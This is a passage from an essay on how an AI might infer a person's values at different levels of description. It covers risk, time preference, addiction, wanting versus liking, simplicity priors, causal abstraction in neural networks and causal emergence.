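To test this, the researchers gave each of 20 Columbia students several hundred choices between a sure sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of a prize worth between one and four times as much. They used awkward figures to discourage exact arithmetic, and repeated each choice several times in random order because the model predicts how often a student will gamble as well as her usual choice. The students' choices depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure sum, although they were less sensitive to it when the sure sum was $31.40. For 19 of the 20, the evidence favoured a single curve for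 all the sure sums over a separate curve for each. The model also outperformed rivals that combined a curved utility function with random errors. The odds in its favour over the closest rival were more than 10²⁶ to 1, assuming that one of the models compared is the true one.

These odds are less persuasive than they look, since the true model may not have been in the comparison. A better reason to take the account seriously is that it explains both the randomness and the caution with one number, *ν*. The students who chose more erratically also tended to be more cautious. A theory with separate settings for taste and error gives no reason to expect this. In a replication that Khaw and colleagues cite, people who were worse at comparing clouds of dots were also more cautious about bets, which would be odd if their caution were just a taste for safety.

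The noisy account also explains why one person can appear to have opposite attitudes to risk. Suppose Greta receives $1,000 and can then have another $500 for certain or an even chance of another $1,000. Or suppose she receives $2,000 and must then lose $500 for certain or take an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, she can end up with $1,500 for certain or take an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects took the certain option in the version with gains and gambled in the version with losses. On this account, Greta wants the most money in both, but her estimate of the larger sum shrinks, which makes a possible gain look worse and a possible loss look better. A follow-up, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), uses noise to explain why people's attitudes to risk depend more on the stakes when they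 price a gamble than when they choose between options.

However, the goal is an assumption of the model. Khaw and colleagues assume that people would maximize their expected wealth if they could represent the sums exactly, and then show that noise can account for departures from this goal. In their model, a person behaves as if she assigned a nonlinear utility to each gain. A neuroscientist who recorded a value signal downstream of the noise would presumably find this nonlinear quantity and agree with an economist that Greta is cautious. Only someone who considered what the whole procedure was optimized to achieve would conclude that she wasn't.

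### Boxes with no risk in them

If caution about bets comes from the difficulty of valuing them, it should also appear when people price something that is just as hard to value but carries no risk. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to price sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes each contained $25 and 10 were empty. Under the lottery rule, the experimenter would open one box at random and pay its contents. Under the "mirror" rule, the experimenter would open all the boxes and pay the average, which is $22.50 for certain. Pricing the set below $22.50 under the mirror rule is therefore a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

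With lotteries, people typically pay too much for a small chance of a gain and too little for a large chance, and the pattern reverses for losses. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated such results. In several versions of an experiment with 673 subjects in total, Oprea found this fourfold pattern in the mirrors too, at about the same strength. He also found something resembling loss aversion in tasks where nobody could lose. The people who made the largest errors with mirrors also departed furthest from expected value with lotteries. Oprea concluded that these patterns reveal little about people's tastes for risk and shouldn't count in judging their welfare.

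Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) replied in *Decisions Under Risk Are Decisions Under Complexity Comment* that the design had confused people. Three quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong, and these subjects often preferred options that were plainly worse. The remaining quarter largely valued mirrors correctly. In a revised version, announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, they added that noisy answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern.

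Suppose 100 people price a mirror in which 10 boxes contain $25, so that it is worth $2.50. Eighty of them get it right, and twenty pick a figure at random between $0 and $25. The random answers average $12.50, so the mean price is $4.50. For the mirror worth $22.50, the same mix of answers gives a mean of $20.50. Judged by the mean, people seem to overvalue the small share of filled boxes and undervalue the large one, but the median price is right for both.

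Much of the dispute has been about this choice of statistic. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, showed that among subjects who had made no errors in training, the mean prices of mirrors still departed from expected value in the direction of prospect theory. He argued that the median did not show this because it happened to fall among the people who answered correctly. He also said that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that errors fell sharply as people worked through them. Simonsohn (2025), in *“Complexity” 2*, defended the median.

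About three quarters of the deviations ran in the direction of prospect theory. This seems to be Oprea's strongest point, but random answers would produce much the same pattern. Someone who picks a figure at random will overprice the $2.50 mirror nine times out of ten. The correlation between a person's errors with mirrors and with lotteries, which also held among subjects who made no training errors, is harder to judge because people could be simplifying both tasks in the same way, or some could be careless throughout.

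In a larger and more helpful study, *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 subjects and 74,000 decisions. When they stressed that the riskless tasks carried no risk, or looked only at tasks that subjects had understood, caution about small stakes remained strong in the risky tasks but shrank sharply in the riskless ones. They attributed what was left to causes that don't imply any error in the risky choices.

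This counts against Oprea's broad conclusion. It counts less against Khaw and colleagues, who accept that people can calculate exactly once they recognize a problem as arithmetic. A mirror is more obviously an arithmetic problem than a lottery is, so people may calculate the mirror's value but rely on their approximate sense of number for the lottery.

Bernheim and colleagues also compared three ways of telling an error from a preference, and got conflicting results. When they checked whether people had misunderstood the bets, they found no sign that the caution was an error. Comparing risky tasks with riskless ones suggested that it was an error, at least before they removed the confusion. When they asked people how confident they were, low confidence went with the choices that weren't cautious, which would suggest that the willingness to gamble was the error. But people often reported low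 confidence because they weren't sure the gamble would pay off or because they liked both options about equally, so an AI that treated every hesitation as a sign of error would misread them.

Here is what an AI might do for Greta on each reading.

| Reading | What Greta values | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional level, as utility of wealth | Safety at almost any price | Keep her pension in cash |
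| Intentional level, as loss aversion | Not losing what she has | Give up some return to spare her losses |
| Circuit level, from a value signal downstream of the noise | Larger sums, but by less than their size | Turn down small bets, as she does |
| Cognitive level, as noisy coding | The most money on average | Do the sums for her and take every small bet that favours her |
| Biophysical level, from a copy left to deliberate | Whatever she would conclude with a calculator and unlimited time | Wait for the copy's answer, or predict it |

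The differences are large. Over a thousand coin tosses like the one she refused, Greta would gain $5,000 on average, with about a 7 per cent chance of losing money overall. The copy is also useful as a thought experiment about why she refused. If Greta would accept the bets once she had worked out the odds, she refused them because they were hard to judge. If she would still refuse, at least some of her caution is a preference, and an AI that bet on her behalf would make her life worse.

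### Money now or later

Omar, another invented example, would rather have £100 today than £140 in a month, but he would also rather have £140 in thirteen months than £100 in twelve. Like Nadia, who booked early swims and then stayed in bed, he is less willing to wait when the sooner reward is immediate.

Economists often describe such choices with two numbers. A sum *x* that arrives today is worth *x*, and a sum that arrives in *m* months is worth

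*b* · *d*^*m* · *x*,

where *d* is a steady monthly discount and *b* is a further penalty on everything that isn't immediate. With *b* at 0.6 and *d* at 0.99, Omar values the £140 at £83 when it is a month away, so he takes the £100.

In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues reported that the two numbers might belong to two systems in the brain. They scanned students who were choosing between gift vouchers, some available the same day and others weeks later. Areas including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex were more active when one of the vouchers was immediate. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active whatever the delays, and relatively more active when students chose to wait. McClure and colleagues took this as evidence of an impatient system that responds to immediate rewards and a patient one that weighs rewards at any date.

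Three years later, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher reported evidence for a single value signal. Their subjects chose between $20 at once and larger sums that arrived up to six months later. Activity in the areas supposedly responsible for impatience also followed the value of the delayed sums. It fell with delay at about the rate implied by each person's choices, so it fell slowly in patient people. On this account, an immediate reward excites these areas more because the person choosing values it more. Other studies have similarly found a common signal for rewards of different kinds.

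Suppose an AI manages Omar's money. It will leave out *b* if it accepts the two-system account and reads his values from the patient system, but it will keep *b* if it reads them from the single signal.

| Omar's options | Value of each in the single signal | Value of each in the patient system |
|---|---|---|
| £100 today or £140 in a month | £100 or £83 | £100 or £139 |
| £100 in 12 months or £140 in 13 | £53 or £74 | £89 or £123 |
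| £1,000 today or £4,000 in ten years | £1,000 or £719 | £1,000 or £1,198 |

The readings give the same result in the middle row, where nothing is immediate. In the other two rows, an AI serving the patient system would make Omar wait a month for his money and put his bonus in a pension, while an AI serving the single signal would let him spend both.

Kable and Glimcher's results are hard to reconcile with a brain system that responds only to immediate rewards, but they don't rule out a separate process of self-control. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left lateral prefrontal cortex, and people then chose immediate rewards more often. Neither their ratings of the rewards nor their choices between two delayed rewards changed. The disrupted area may therefore help people act on a valuation without encoding a separate, more patient one.

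Resolving the neural dispute would also leave an AI unsure what Omar values. Even if McClure and colleagues are right, both systems are in Omar's head, and a scanner can't show that the patient one represents his values. Even if Kable and Glimcher are right, Omar could still complain every month that he never manages to save, and an interpreter at the intentional level would count this complaint as evidence about what he wants. Like Nadia's discount curve, *b* could belong either to his values or to his planning. A copy of Omar might not help either, because with centuries of comfortable deliberation ahead of him, the copy would have little use for £100 today.

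Recent work suggests that part of *b* may come from difficulty with calculation, rather than from a preference or weakness of will. Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber and Ryan Oprea found that people also seem impatient in tasks that require a similar calculation but involve no delay. For example, someone might be asked what remains of £100 if it shrinks by 4 per cent once, or 84 times. The correct answers are £96 and about £3. A person who can't work this out may guess £90 and £20, pulling both answers towards the middle. If we read those guesses as attitudes to waiting 1 month and 84 months, she loses 10 per cent of the value in the first month but under 2 per cent a month over seven years. This looks like Omar's pattern, even though her task involved no waiting.

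If Omar's impatience is of this kind, an AI should show him what £100 would grow to and leave the choice to him, with no need to lock anything away. However, Bernheim and colleagues note that the case for calling this kind of discounting a mistake rests partly on people's low confidence in their answers, and they found confidence to be an unreliable measure for risky choices. Their warning about people who confuse a riskless task with a risky one may also apply to tasks that resemble waiting. Mistakes in arithmetic can't explain why someone opens a bar of chocolate she meant to save for the weekend.

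### The smoker who planned it

In 1988 Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that stable preferences and foresight can explain even a long smoking habit. In their theory, a person's enjoyment of an addictive good depends on how much of it they have used before. Past use can lower their overall enjoyment while making the next dose matter more to them, and they take both effects into account.

This can lead someone into a habit she doesn't enjoy. For example, these invented numbers show how much enjoyment Ruth gets from one year.

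| | Smokes this year | Doesn't smoke this year |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't smoke last year | 4 | 0 |
| Smoked last year | −1 | −6 |

Once Ruth has the habit, smoking gives her −1 instead of 4, but the gap between smoking and abstaining has widened from 4 to 5. Suppose she gives each year 0.7 times the weight of the year before. Starting and never stopping is then worth 4 − 0.7/(1 − 0.7), or about 1.7, which is better than the 0 she would get from never starting. After the first year she regrets her position, but quitting for good is worth −6 and carrying on is worth about −3.3, so she keeps smoking. With a weight of 0.9, she would never start. If she already had the habit, she would quit at once, since carrying on would be worth −10.

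On this reading, a miserable addict may still be doing the best she can, and stopping her by force would make her more miserable. An AI that accepted this reading would give Ruth accurate information about cancer, find her the cheapest cigarettes, and help her quit only if she chose to.

The theory predicts that smokers will cut down before an expected price rise. In 2001, Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found evidence that they do, but also showed that smokers with a penalty like Omar's *b* would do the same. Evidence of foresight therefore supports neither view of what Ruth wants. If the long-run preferences of a smoker with such a penalty are the ones that count, a tax that discourages her from smoking can make her better off, even if her smoke harms nobody else.

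### The smoker who saw an ashtray

In 2004, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a different account of addiction, in which drugs interfere with a process by which the brain learns to forecast pleasure from cues. In a "cold" state, a person weighs her options sensibly. A cue such as an ashtray or a familiar bar can put her in a "hot" state, in which she uses the drug whatever her preferences are. She knows this about herself, so while cold she may avoid the bar or book into a clinic.

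Zhu gives a formula for a softer version of this idea. The utility on which a person acts is

*U* = *λu*ᴸ + (1 − *λ*)*u*ˢ,

where *u*ᴸ is her long-run utility, *u*ˢ is her short-run utility, and *λ* is the weight on the long run, which cues may reduce. Suppose a cigarette is worth −4 to Ruth in the long run and 6 in the short run, and not smoking is worth 0. At home, *λ* is 0.8, the cigarette comes to −2, and she leaves it alone. In the bar, *λ* falls to 0.3, the same cigarette comes to 3, and she smokes it.

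An AI that took *u*ᴸ to be Ruth's value would plan her route home to avoid the bar. It wouldn't rely on raising the price of cigarettes, because a person in a fully hot state smokes at any price and would have less money left for everything else. An AI that took *U* to be her value would discourage her from smoking at home and hand her a cigarette in the bar.

Someone sympathetic to Becker and Murphy could accept every number in this example and say that Ruth's tastes change when she walks into a bar, as most people's do. A brain scan might help to show when *λ* falls, since Zhu points out that people are bad at reporting how a cue affected them once the moment has passed. But no scan can show that *u*ᴸ is the utility to serve. Reading the brain's learned values wouldn't avoid this problem, because in Zhu's model a person learns from the utility she acts on, so Ruth's evenings in the bar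 will have trained her brain to value the bar. Governments also don't always wait for such evidence, and Zhu notes that the United Kingdom justified its Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 without any neural measurement.

### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge and his colleagues have found a real division between "wanting", the pull that a reward or its cue exerts on behaviour, and "liking", the pleasure of having it. They measure liking in rats by watching the animals' faces. Rats, like human babies, stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter.

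When Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But they responded to sugar on the tongue with as much apparent pleasure as before. Other experiments increased wanting without changing liking. Mutant mice with extra dopamine worked harder for a sweet reward without seeming to enjoy it more. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, made rats press a lever much more for sugar when they encountered a cue for it, but they showed no more pleasure at the taste. Opioid drugs in a small part of the nucleus accumbens did increase the pleasure.

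In another experiment, rats learned that a lever appeared before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they kept away from the lever. The researchers then made the rats salt-deficient for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever associated it with a disgusting taste. A record of past rewards wouldn't have predicted this, because how much the rats wanted the lever depended on the state of their bodies at that moment.

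Berridge and Robinson argue that addictive drugs make the wanting system increasingly sensitive to cues, while liking stays the same or falls. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, which fits the idea. There is less direct evidence for smoking, and a rat's tongue movements are only an indirect measure of pleasure. But wanting and liking respond separately to drugs and injuries, so the difference between them is more than the name of a term in an equation. This is a problem for the common value signal, because a signal calibrated against choices may follow wanting, which can persist when the pleasure has gone.

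For Ruth, the readings now divide further.

| Reading | What Ruth values | What the AI would do |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional level, as rational addiction | Smoking, given the habit she has | Inform her and keep her supplied |
| Cognitive level, as cue-triggered error | What she would choose when no cue is present | Keep her away from ashtrays and bars |
| Circuit level, from the wanting system | Cigarettes, most of all near a cue | Offer her one when she sees the ashtray |
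| Circuit level, from the liking system | Whatever she actually enjoys | Replace cigarettes with better pleasures |
| Biophysical level, as a tendency towards some states | A steady level of nicotine | Put a patch on her arm |

Berridge distinguishes this cue-driven pull from ordinary wanting. Ruth can want, in the ordinary sense, to stop smoking because she hopes to see her grandchildren grow up. Neither of the two circuit readings captures that hope. An AI that followed Sotala's provisional preference for liking over wanting would not supply cigarettes she no longer enjoys, but it would value her grandchildren only for the pleasure they bring her.

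### Where a new name is the only difference

The wanting and liking systems are the clearest case in which the values attributed to a person really change with the level of description. From Ruth's choices alone, we would attribute one value to her, but the experiments suggest two, which can favour different actions. If the noisy coding account is right about Greta, her values also look different at the lower level, because the account implies that she would take more small bets if she could represent the sums precisely. Someone who simply dislikes risk would not. Omar's case is similar, since part of his impatience would disappear if somebody did the arithmetic for him.

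The remaining part of Omar's *b* and Ruth's *λ* is different. An economist, a psychologist and a neuroscientist could agree on the size of each, the circuits involved and what either person will do next, and still disagree over whether to call it a value or a bias. Prospect theory has had this problem for decades. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says that it has always been a "descriptive theory" and that researchers have long been ambivalent about what it describes. The choice of name doesn't matter to an economist who only wants to predict behaviour, but it determines whether Omar gets his £100 today.

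So some of the apparent conflict between levels comes from the people describing them. An economist who reads choices as preferences and a psychologist who reads the same choices as errors use different standards of welfare as well as different levels of description. Someone could describe Ruth entirely at the cognitive level and still have to decide whether *λ* belonged to her values.

Sometimes neither the level nor the name makes any difference. Ines has walked all day in the heat without a drink. She says she is thirsty and would pay a great deal for water. Whatever procedure she uses to choose, she chooses water. Cells in her hypothalamus are responding to the concentration of salt in her blood, her brain's value signals will be higher for water than for any alternative, and the first mouthful will be as pleasant as she expects. An AI that read her values at any of these levels would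 give her water. But the levels can differ even for water. A marathon runner who drinks on a fixed schedule can dilute her blood dangerously, and an AI that followed her plan would then hand her another cup when she needed to stop drinking.

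## Can simplicity or causal structure pick the level?

When the runner plans to drink another cup of water that her blood doesn't need, an AI needs a reason to follow either her plan or the state of her blood. The most useful reason would be a fact about her that people could check regardless of their ethical views. Perhaps one description of her is simpler than the others, or better captures what causes what.

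### The shortest description

Armstrong and Mindermann tested simplicity in a favorable case, where the observer already knows a person's whole policy and only has to split it into what the person wants (the reward) and how they pursue it (the planner).

Leo, an invented man, faces only two situations: cake on the table or cake in the cupboard. In either one, he can eat some or leave it. He eats the cake when it is on the table and leaves it when it is in the cupboard.

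Suppose a reward only ranks eating against leaving in each situation. There are four possible rewards and four possible policies. A planner assigns one policy to each reward, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners and 1,024 pairs of a planner and a reward. Leo's policy rules out three quarters of these pairs, but the 256 pairs that remain include 64 for each reward. So even knowing everything Leo will ever do would not help an observer work out what he wants, if the observer started with no opinion about how he plans.

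Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general case, that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy regardless. They also cite a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever an AI does for such a person, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under at least one reward it can't rule out.

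Scientists with too many hypotheses usually prefer the simpler ones. Here are five of the pairs that fit Leo. Each length includes one bit for each choice between two options, but excludes the few bits needed to specify the kind of pair.

| Leo's planner | What he wants | Bits | What an AI would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the better action if the cake is in the cupboard, the worse if it is on the table | To leave the cake | 3 | Put the cake in the cupboard |
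| Takes the better action if the cake is on the table, the worse if it is in the cupboard | To eat the cake | 3 | Put the cake on the table |
| Always takes the better action | To eat cake on tables and leave cake in cupboards | 2 | Nothing |
| Always takes the worse action | To leave cake on tables and eat cake in cupboards | 2 | Stop him every time |
| Does what Leo does, whatever the reward | Nothing | 2 | Whatever it likes |

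Most people would choose the reading in the top row, in which Leo is trying to avoid cake but gives in when he sees it. That reading is a bit longer than three readings that nobody would take seriously, and exactly as long as one in which he has the opposite goal.

The same thing happens with more realistic policies. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, which Ku's search also relies on. Applying a planner to its reward yields the policy, so no planner-reward pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy itself. Turning the policy into any of the three absurd pairs takes only a few extra symbols, so all three are close to the minimum. Reversing a pair takes only two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward, so a sensible pair and its opposite are always about equally simple.

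These results depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could use a single character to stand for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations such as negation are short. The restriction is reasonable, but it means that even choosing a simplicity measure requires judging which languages are natural.

Other measures of simplicity don't help. If we penalize running time, the planner that ignores its reward still does well, because it takes no longer to run than the policy. If we count only the complexity of the reward, the simplest reward is zero everywhere. If we count only the complexity of the planner, one that always takes the better action is among the simplest. And if we require the planner and reward to be equally complex, we can still meet that requirement by using one absurd pair in some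 situations and a different one in the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to expect that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones, though they don't prove it. The sensible pair has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people would have to get such differences right. Judgements about what is irrational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions. A sensible account of Leo would therefore contain information about whoever was judging him as well as about Leo.

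The shortest accounts of behaviour are little more than the behaviour itself, so simplicity doesn't select a level at which an AI could find out what Leo wants. It can still rule out needlessly elaborate descriptions, and a short description can show that a pattern is real, as Dennett argued. People can read one another's wants and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share further assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative because they encode beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

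### What a look inside would add

An AI with a model of Leo's brain would know both what his policy is and how he produces it. This is a large advantage, and it rules out several of the absurd readings.

Suppose the model contains a quantity *v* that is lower for eating cake than for leaving it, and a circuit that normally takes the option with the higher *v*. The sight of cake activates a separate route that bypasses this comparison. An AI can raise *v* for eating in the model and check whether Leo fetches the cake when it is in the cupboard. If he does, his planner doesn't ignore every reward. If *v* stays the same when the cake moves to the table, he doesn't have a special desire for cake on tables.

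The reversed reading is still possible, as it was with the animal at the dispenser. Someone could say that *v* measures how bad an option seems to Leo, and every experiment on the model would come out the same. Looking inside the brain reduces the number of candidates, but to reject the reversed reading, the AI also needs a reason for calling *v* a want, such as its connection to pleasure or to what Leo says he hopes for.

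We also can't assume that the absurd readings are ruled out. The proof that any reward fits any policy still holds if the "policy" includes everything Leo's neurons do, because a planner that ignores its reward can produce that activity too. We can exclude such a planner only by requiring the planner and the reward to be real parts of the brain, and then we need to know what it takes for a physical object to contain an algorithm.

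### The rock that computes everything

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that it takes almost nothing to run an algorithm. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose one alternates between two states, "wanting food" and "not wanting food". A rock's atoms keep moving, so it never returns to exactly the same physical state, and over six seconds it passes through states *r*₁ to *r*₆. If we define "wanting food" as *r*₁, *r*₃ or *r*₅, and "not wanting food" as *r*₂, *r*₄ or *r*₆, the rock's states match the automaton's at every step. With other groupings, the same six seconds would match six steps of any other automaton. If such a match is enough to run an algorithm, a brain runs all of them, and an AI could find any values in it.

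David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a proper map must also be right about what would have happened in other conditions. This is because an automaton's rule covers every state the machine could be in, including those it never enters. Putnam's map covers only the six states the rock went through. If someone had warmed the rock after two seconds, we could not use the map to tell whether it wanted food.

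Chalmers showed that this requirement is still too weak. Suppose the rock contains parts that work as a clock and a dial, where a dial is a part that can have any of many settings and keeps the one it has. Someone can map each dial setting to a different starting state of the automaton and use the clock to count the steps. The map is then correct about what would have happened from every starting state, so the rock again counts as running the automaton.

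His solution was to look at the parts of a state. Leo's decision procedure has several variables, such as whether he can see the cake, how good eating it seems and how tired he is. Each variable needs its own physical part, and the parts must affect one another as the procedure specifies for every combination of their values. Twenty variables with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, and it is extremely unlikely that a rock would have twenty parts that responded correctly to all of them.

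This is a convincing answer to Putnam, but it does little to help us choose a level. Chalmers accepted that one object can run many algorithms at once. A brain that meets his standard for a detailed procedure can also meet it for coarser ones. So the standard rules out rocks and contrived readings of brains, but a person's circuits, cognitive procedure and wants may all meet it.

### Swapping the parts of a neural network

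Computer scientists have turned a similar requirement into a test for artificial neural networks, where they can inspect and alter every part. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a map between their states such that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and we think it adds the first two and then the third. We run it on 5, 3 and 9, and record the activity in the part we think holds the subtotal, 8. Then we run it on 1, 2 and 4, but replace that part's activity with the recording. If we are right about the subtotal, the network should now answer 12. Researchers repeat such swaps many times and report how often the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

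The result depends on which maps researchers allow. The strictest kind gives each variable its own neurons, as Chalmers's solution would suggest. But one neuron often serves several functions, so researchers commonly use linear maps, which let a variable correspond to a weighted sum of activity across a whole layer. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any map is allowed and five conditions hold, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it. Two of the conditions are that each layer preserves enough information to tell any two inputs apart and that every answer is reachable from every layer.

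The proof depends on letting the map be as complicated as necessary. If a layer's activity identifies the input, such a map can recover the input and calculate the value of the algorithm's variable. When someone swaps in a new value, the map can also find a pattern of activity that makes the later layers give the required answer. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, whether or not the network uses it.

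Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They gave language models sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With a complicated map, the swaps produced the right answer 100 per cent of the time in models whose weights were still random and which couldn't do the task. In another test, a small network with random weights scored over 80 per cent for an algorithm that compares two pairs of objects.

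Linear maps gave more believable results. In the largest language model, they came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's skill. Even so, Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify insisting on linear maps, and other researchers have found information that networks seem to encode in non-linear ways. The choice of map also affects where an algorithm appears to be. In the small network, linear maps worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, while complicated maps worked almost equally well in all layers.

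For anyone hoping to read values, the most useful result is that when the researchers fitted a complicated map using one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that had found something real ought to have worked for new names. A claim to have found Leo's wants in his brain could be tested the same way, with foods that weren't used to build the map. This would rule out maps that only fit the examples used to build them, though several different maps might still pass.

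### Forty-five thousand explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks so small that they could list nearly all the possibilities. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, had learned "exclusive or", a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many formulas compute this function, including 56 that are at most three logic gates deep.

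The differences could matter a great deal if the network were a person. Suppose Dora goes to family dinners only when exactly one of her two brothers is going. She may check that at least one will be there but not both, because she likes company but hates their quarrels. Or she may check whether Tom is coming without Sam, or Sam without Tom, because she wants a brother to herself. Either reason leads to the same choices so far. But if the brothers made peace and both were going to dinner, Dora would join them if she had only been avoiding their quarrels, and stay home if she wanted one brother to herself.

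Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could do the whole task alone. They found 85, and the units in each could be consistently read as logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two algorithms and looked for places in the network where every swap would match the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

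As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first kind of search, and from 8 to about 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match for an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading as logic gates. Preferring simpler or sparser explanations didn't reduce them to one. Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss a completely different explanation.

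These are toy networks, and brains may be less ambiguous. When the researchers trained one network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. A brain uses the same neurons for many purposes, which may leave fewer competing explanations. But size alone didn't seem to reduce the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers already contained 3,209 parts that could do their share of the task.

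Méloux et al. looked for conflicts within a single level. Explanations at different levels needn't conflict, and causal abstraction allows for this. If interventions on a brain's circuits match those on a cognitive procedure, and those in turn match interventions on a description of what the person wants, then the circuits also match the description of the wants. The test can therefore accept several levels, and several algorithms at each. One could narrow the choice by requiring the levels to fit together. He et al., who think no level alone gives a complete picture, treat an inconsistency between levels as a reason to investigate further. That is good advice for understanding a brain, but requiring consistency only removes levels that clash with the rest, and an AI would still have to choose among those that remain.

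### Measuring causal strength

A measure of causal strength could, in principle, rank the levels that remain. In 2013 Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed that the best level is the one whose states are most informative about what they cause. Their measure is effective information:

*EI* = *H*(next state) − average of *H*(next state | current state),

where *H* is uncertainty in bits. To calculate it, an experimenter imagines setting the system to each of its states equally often. The measure is high if each state has a predictable outcome and different states have different outcomes.

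Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C, it moves to A, B or C with equal probability. Once in D, it stays there. If the experimenter starts it in each state equally often, all four next states are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. If we know the current state, that uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for A, B and C, and zero for D, which averages to 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits.

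If we now group A, B and C into one state, that group always leads to itself, and D still leads to itself. There is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state overall and none once we know the current state, so the effective information is 1 bit, which is more than any other grouping gives. By this measure the coarser description is causally stronger, although it leaves out detail.

| Description | Effective information, in bits | Share of the most possible with that many states |
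|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D separate | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| A and B grouped | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| A, B and C grouped | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A and B grouped, C and D grouped | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Unlike causal abstraction, the 2013 theory selects a level, the one with the most effective information. Finding that level in a brain would be hard because the number of possible groupings grows so quickly. There are 15 ways to group four states, 4,140 ways to group eight, and over 50 trillion ways to group twenty, so anyone studying a larger system has to rely on shortcuts.

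In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) gave up the idea that only one level counts. He compares a single level to a flat slice through a solid object, and now measures what each level adds on a path from the finest description to a coarser one. In one version of this measure, the share in the right-hand column of the table, the four separate states contribute 0.41, grouping A and B adds 0.17, and adding C to the group adds 0.42. On this account, the finest and coarsest descriptions contribute about equally, and neither replaces the other.

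The 2025 revision can also change how levels rank. Consider eight states in two blocks of four, where each state is equally likely to lead to any state in its own block. The effective information is exactly 1 bit whether we keep the eight states separate or treat each block as one state, so the two levels tie under the 2013 theory. As a share of its maximum, effective information rises from a third to 1, so grouping produces a large gain under the 2025 theory. Hoel regards the tie as a flaw in the old measure that the new one repairs. Someone who wants a single level can still choose, among those with the highest share, the one that groups the states least. But the levels' contributions depend on the path, and Hoel acknowledges that he hasn't yet found a way to combine all the paths.

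A more serious difficulty is what it means to put a system into a grouped state. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Hoel treats this as an average over interventions on the states in the group. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that this makes interventions ambiguous. Total cholesterol, for example, includes two kinds that affect the heart differently, so the effect of raising the total depends on which kind one raises. An average over the two effects may not describe what happens to any patient.

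A small change to the four-state system shows the problem. Let A, B and C be Victor at home, at the office and in the pub, and let D be Victor smoking again for good. From home or the office, he is equally likely to be in any of the three places an hour later. From the pub, he has a 1 in 5 chance of starting to smoke again, and otherwise is equally likely to be in any of the three places. The effective information is still higher with home, office and pub grouped (0.82 bits) than with four separate states (0.70 bits). The grouped description gives Victor a 1 in 15 chance of relapse each hour while he isn't smoking, but the chance is actually zero at home or the office and 1 in 5 in the pub. An AI that used the grouped description would have no reason to steer him away from the pub.

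The mistake doesn't show up in the averages. If Victor is equally likely to start in any of the three places, the grouped description gives exactly the right chance of relapse for every later hour. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) therefore requires that a description reproduce the coarse dynamics and that each coarse state be able to stand in for the fine states it summarizes. "Not smoking" fails the second requirement because it can't be substituted for being in the pub.

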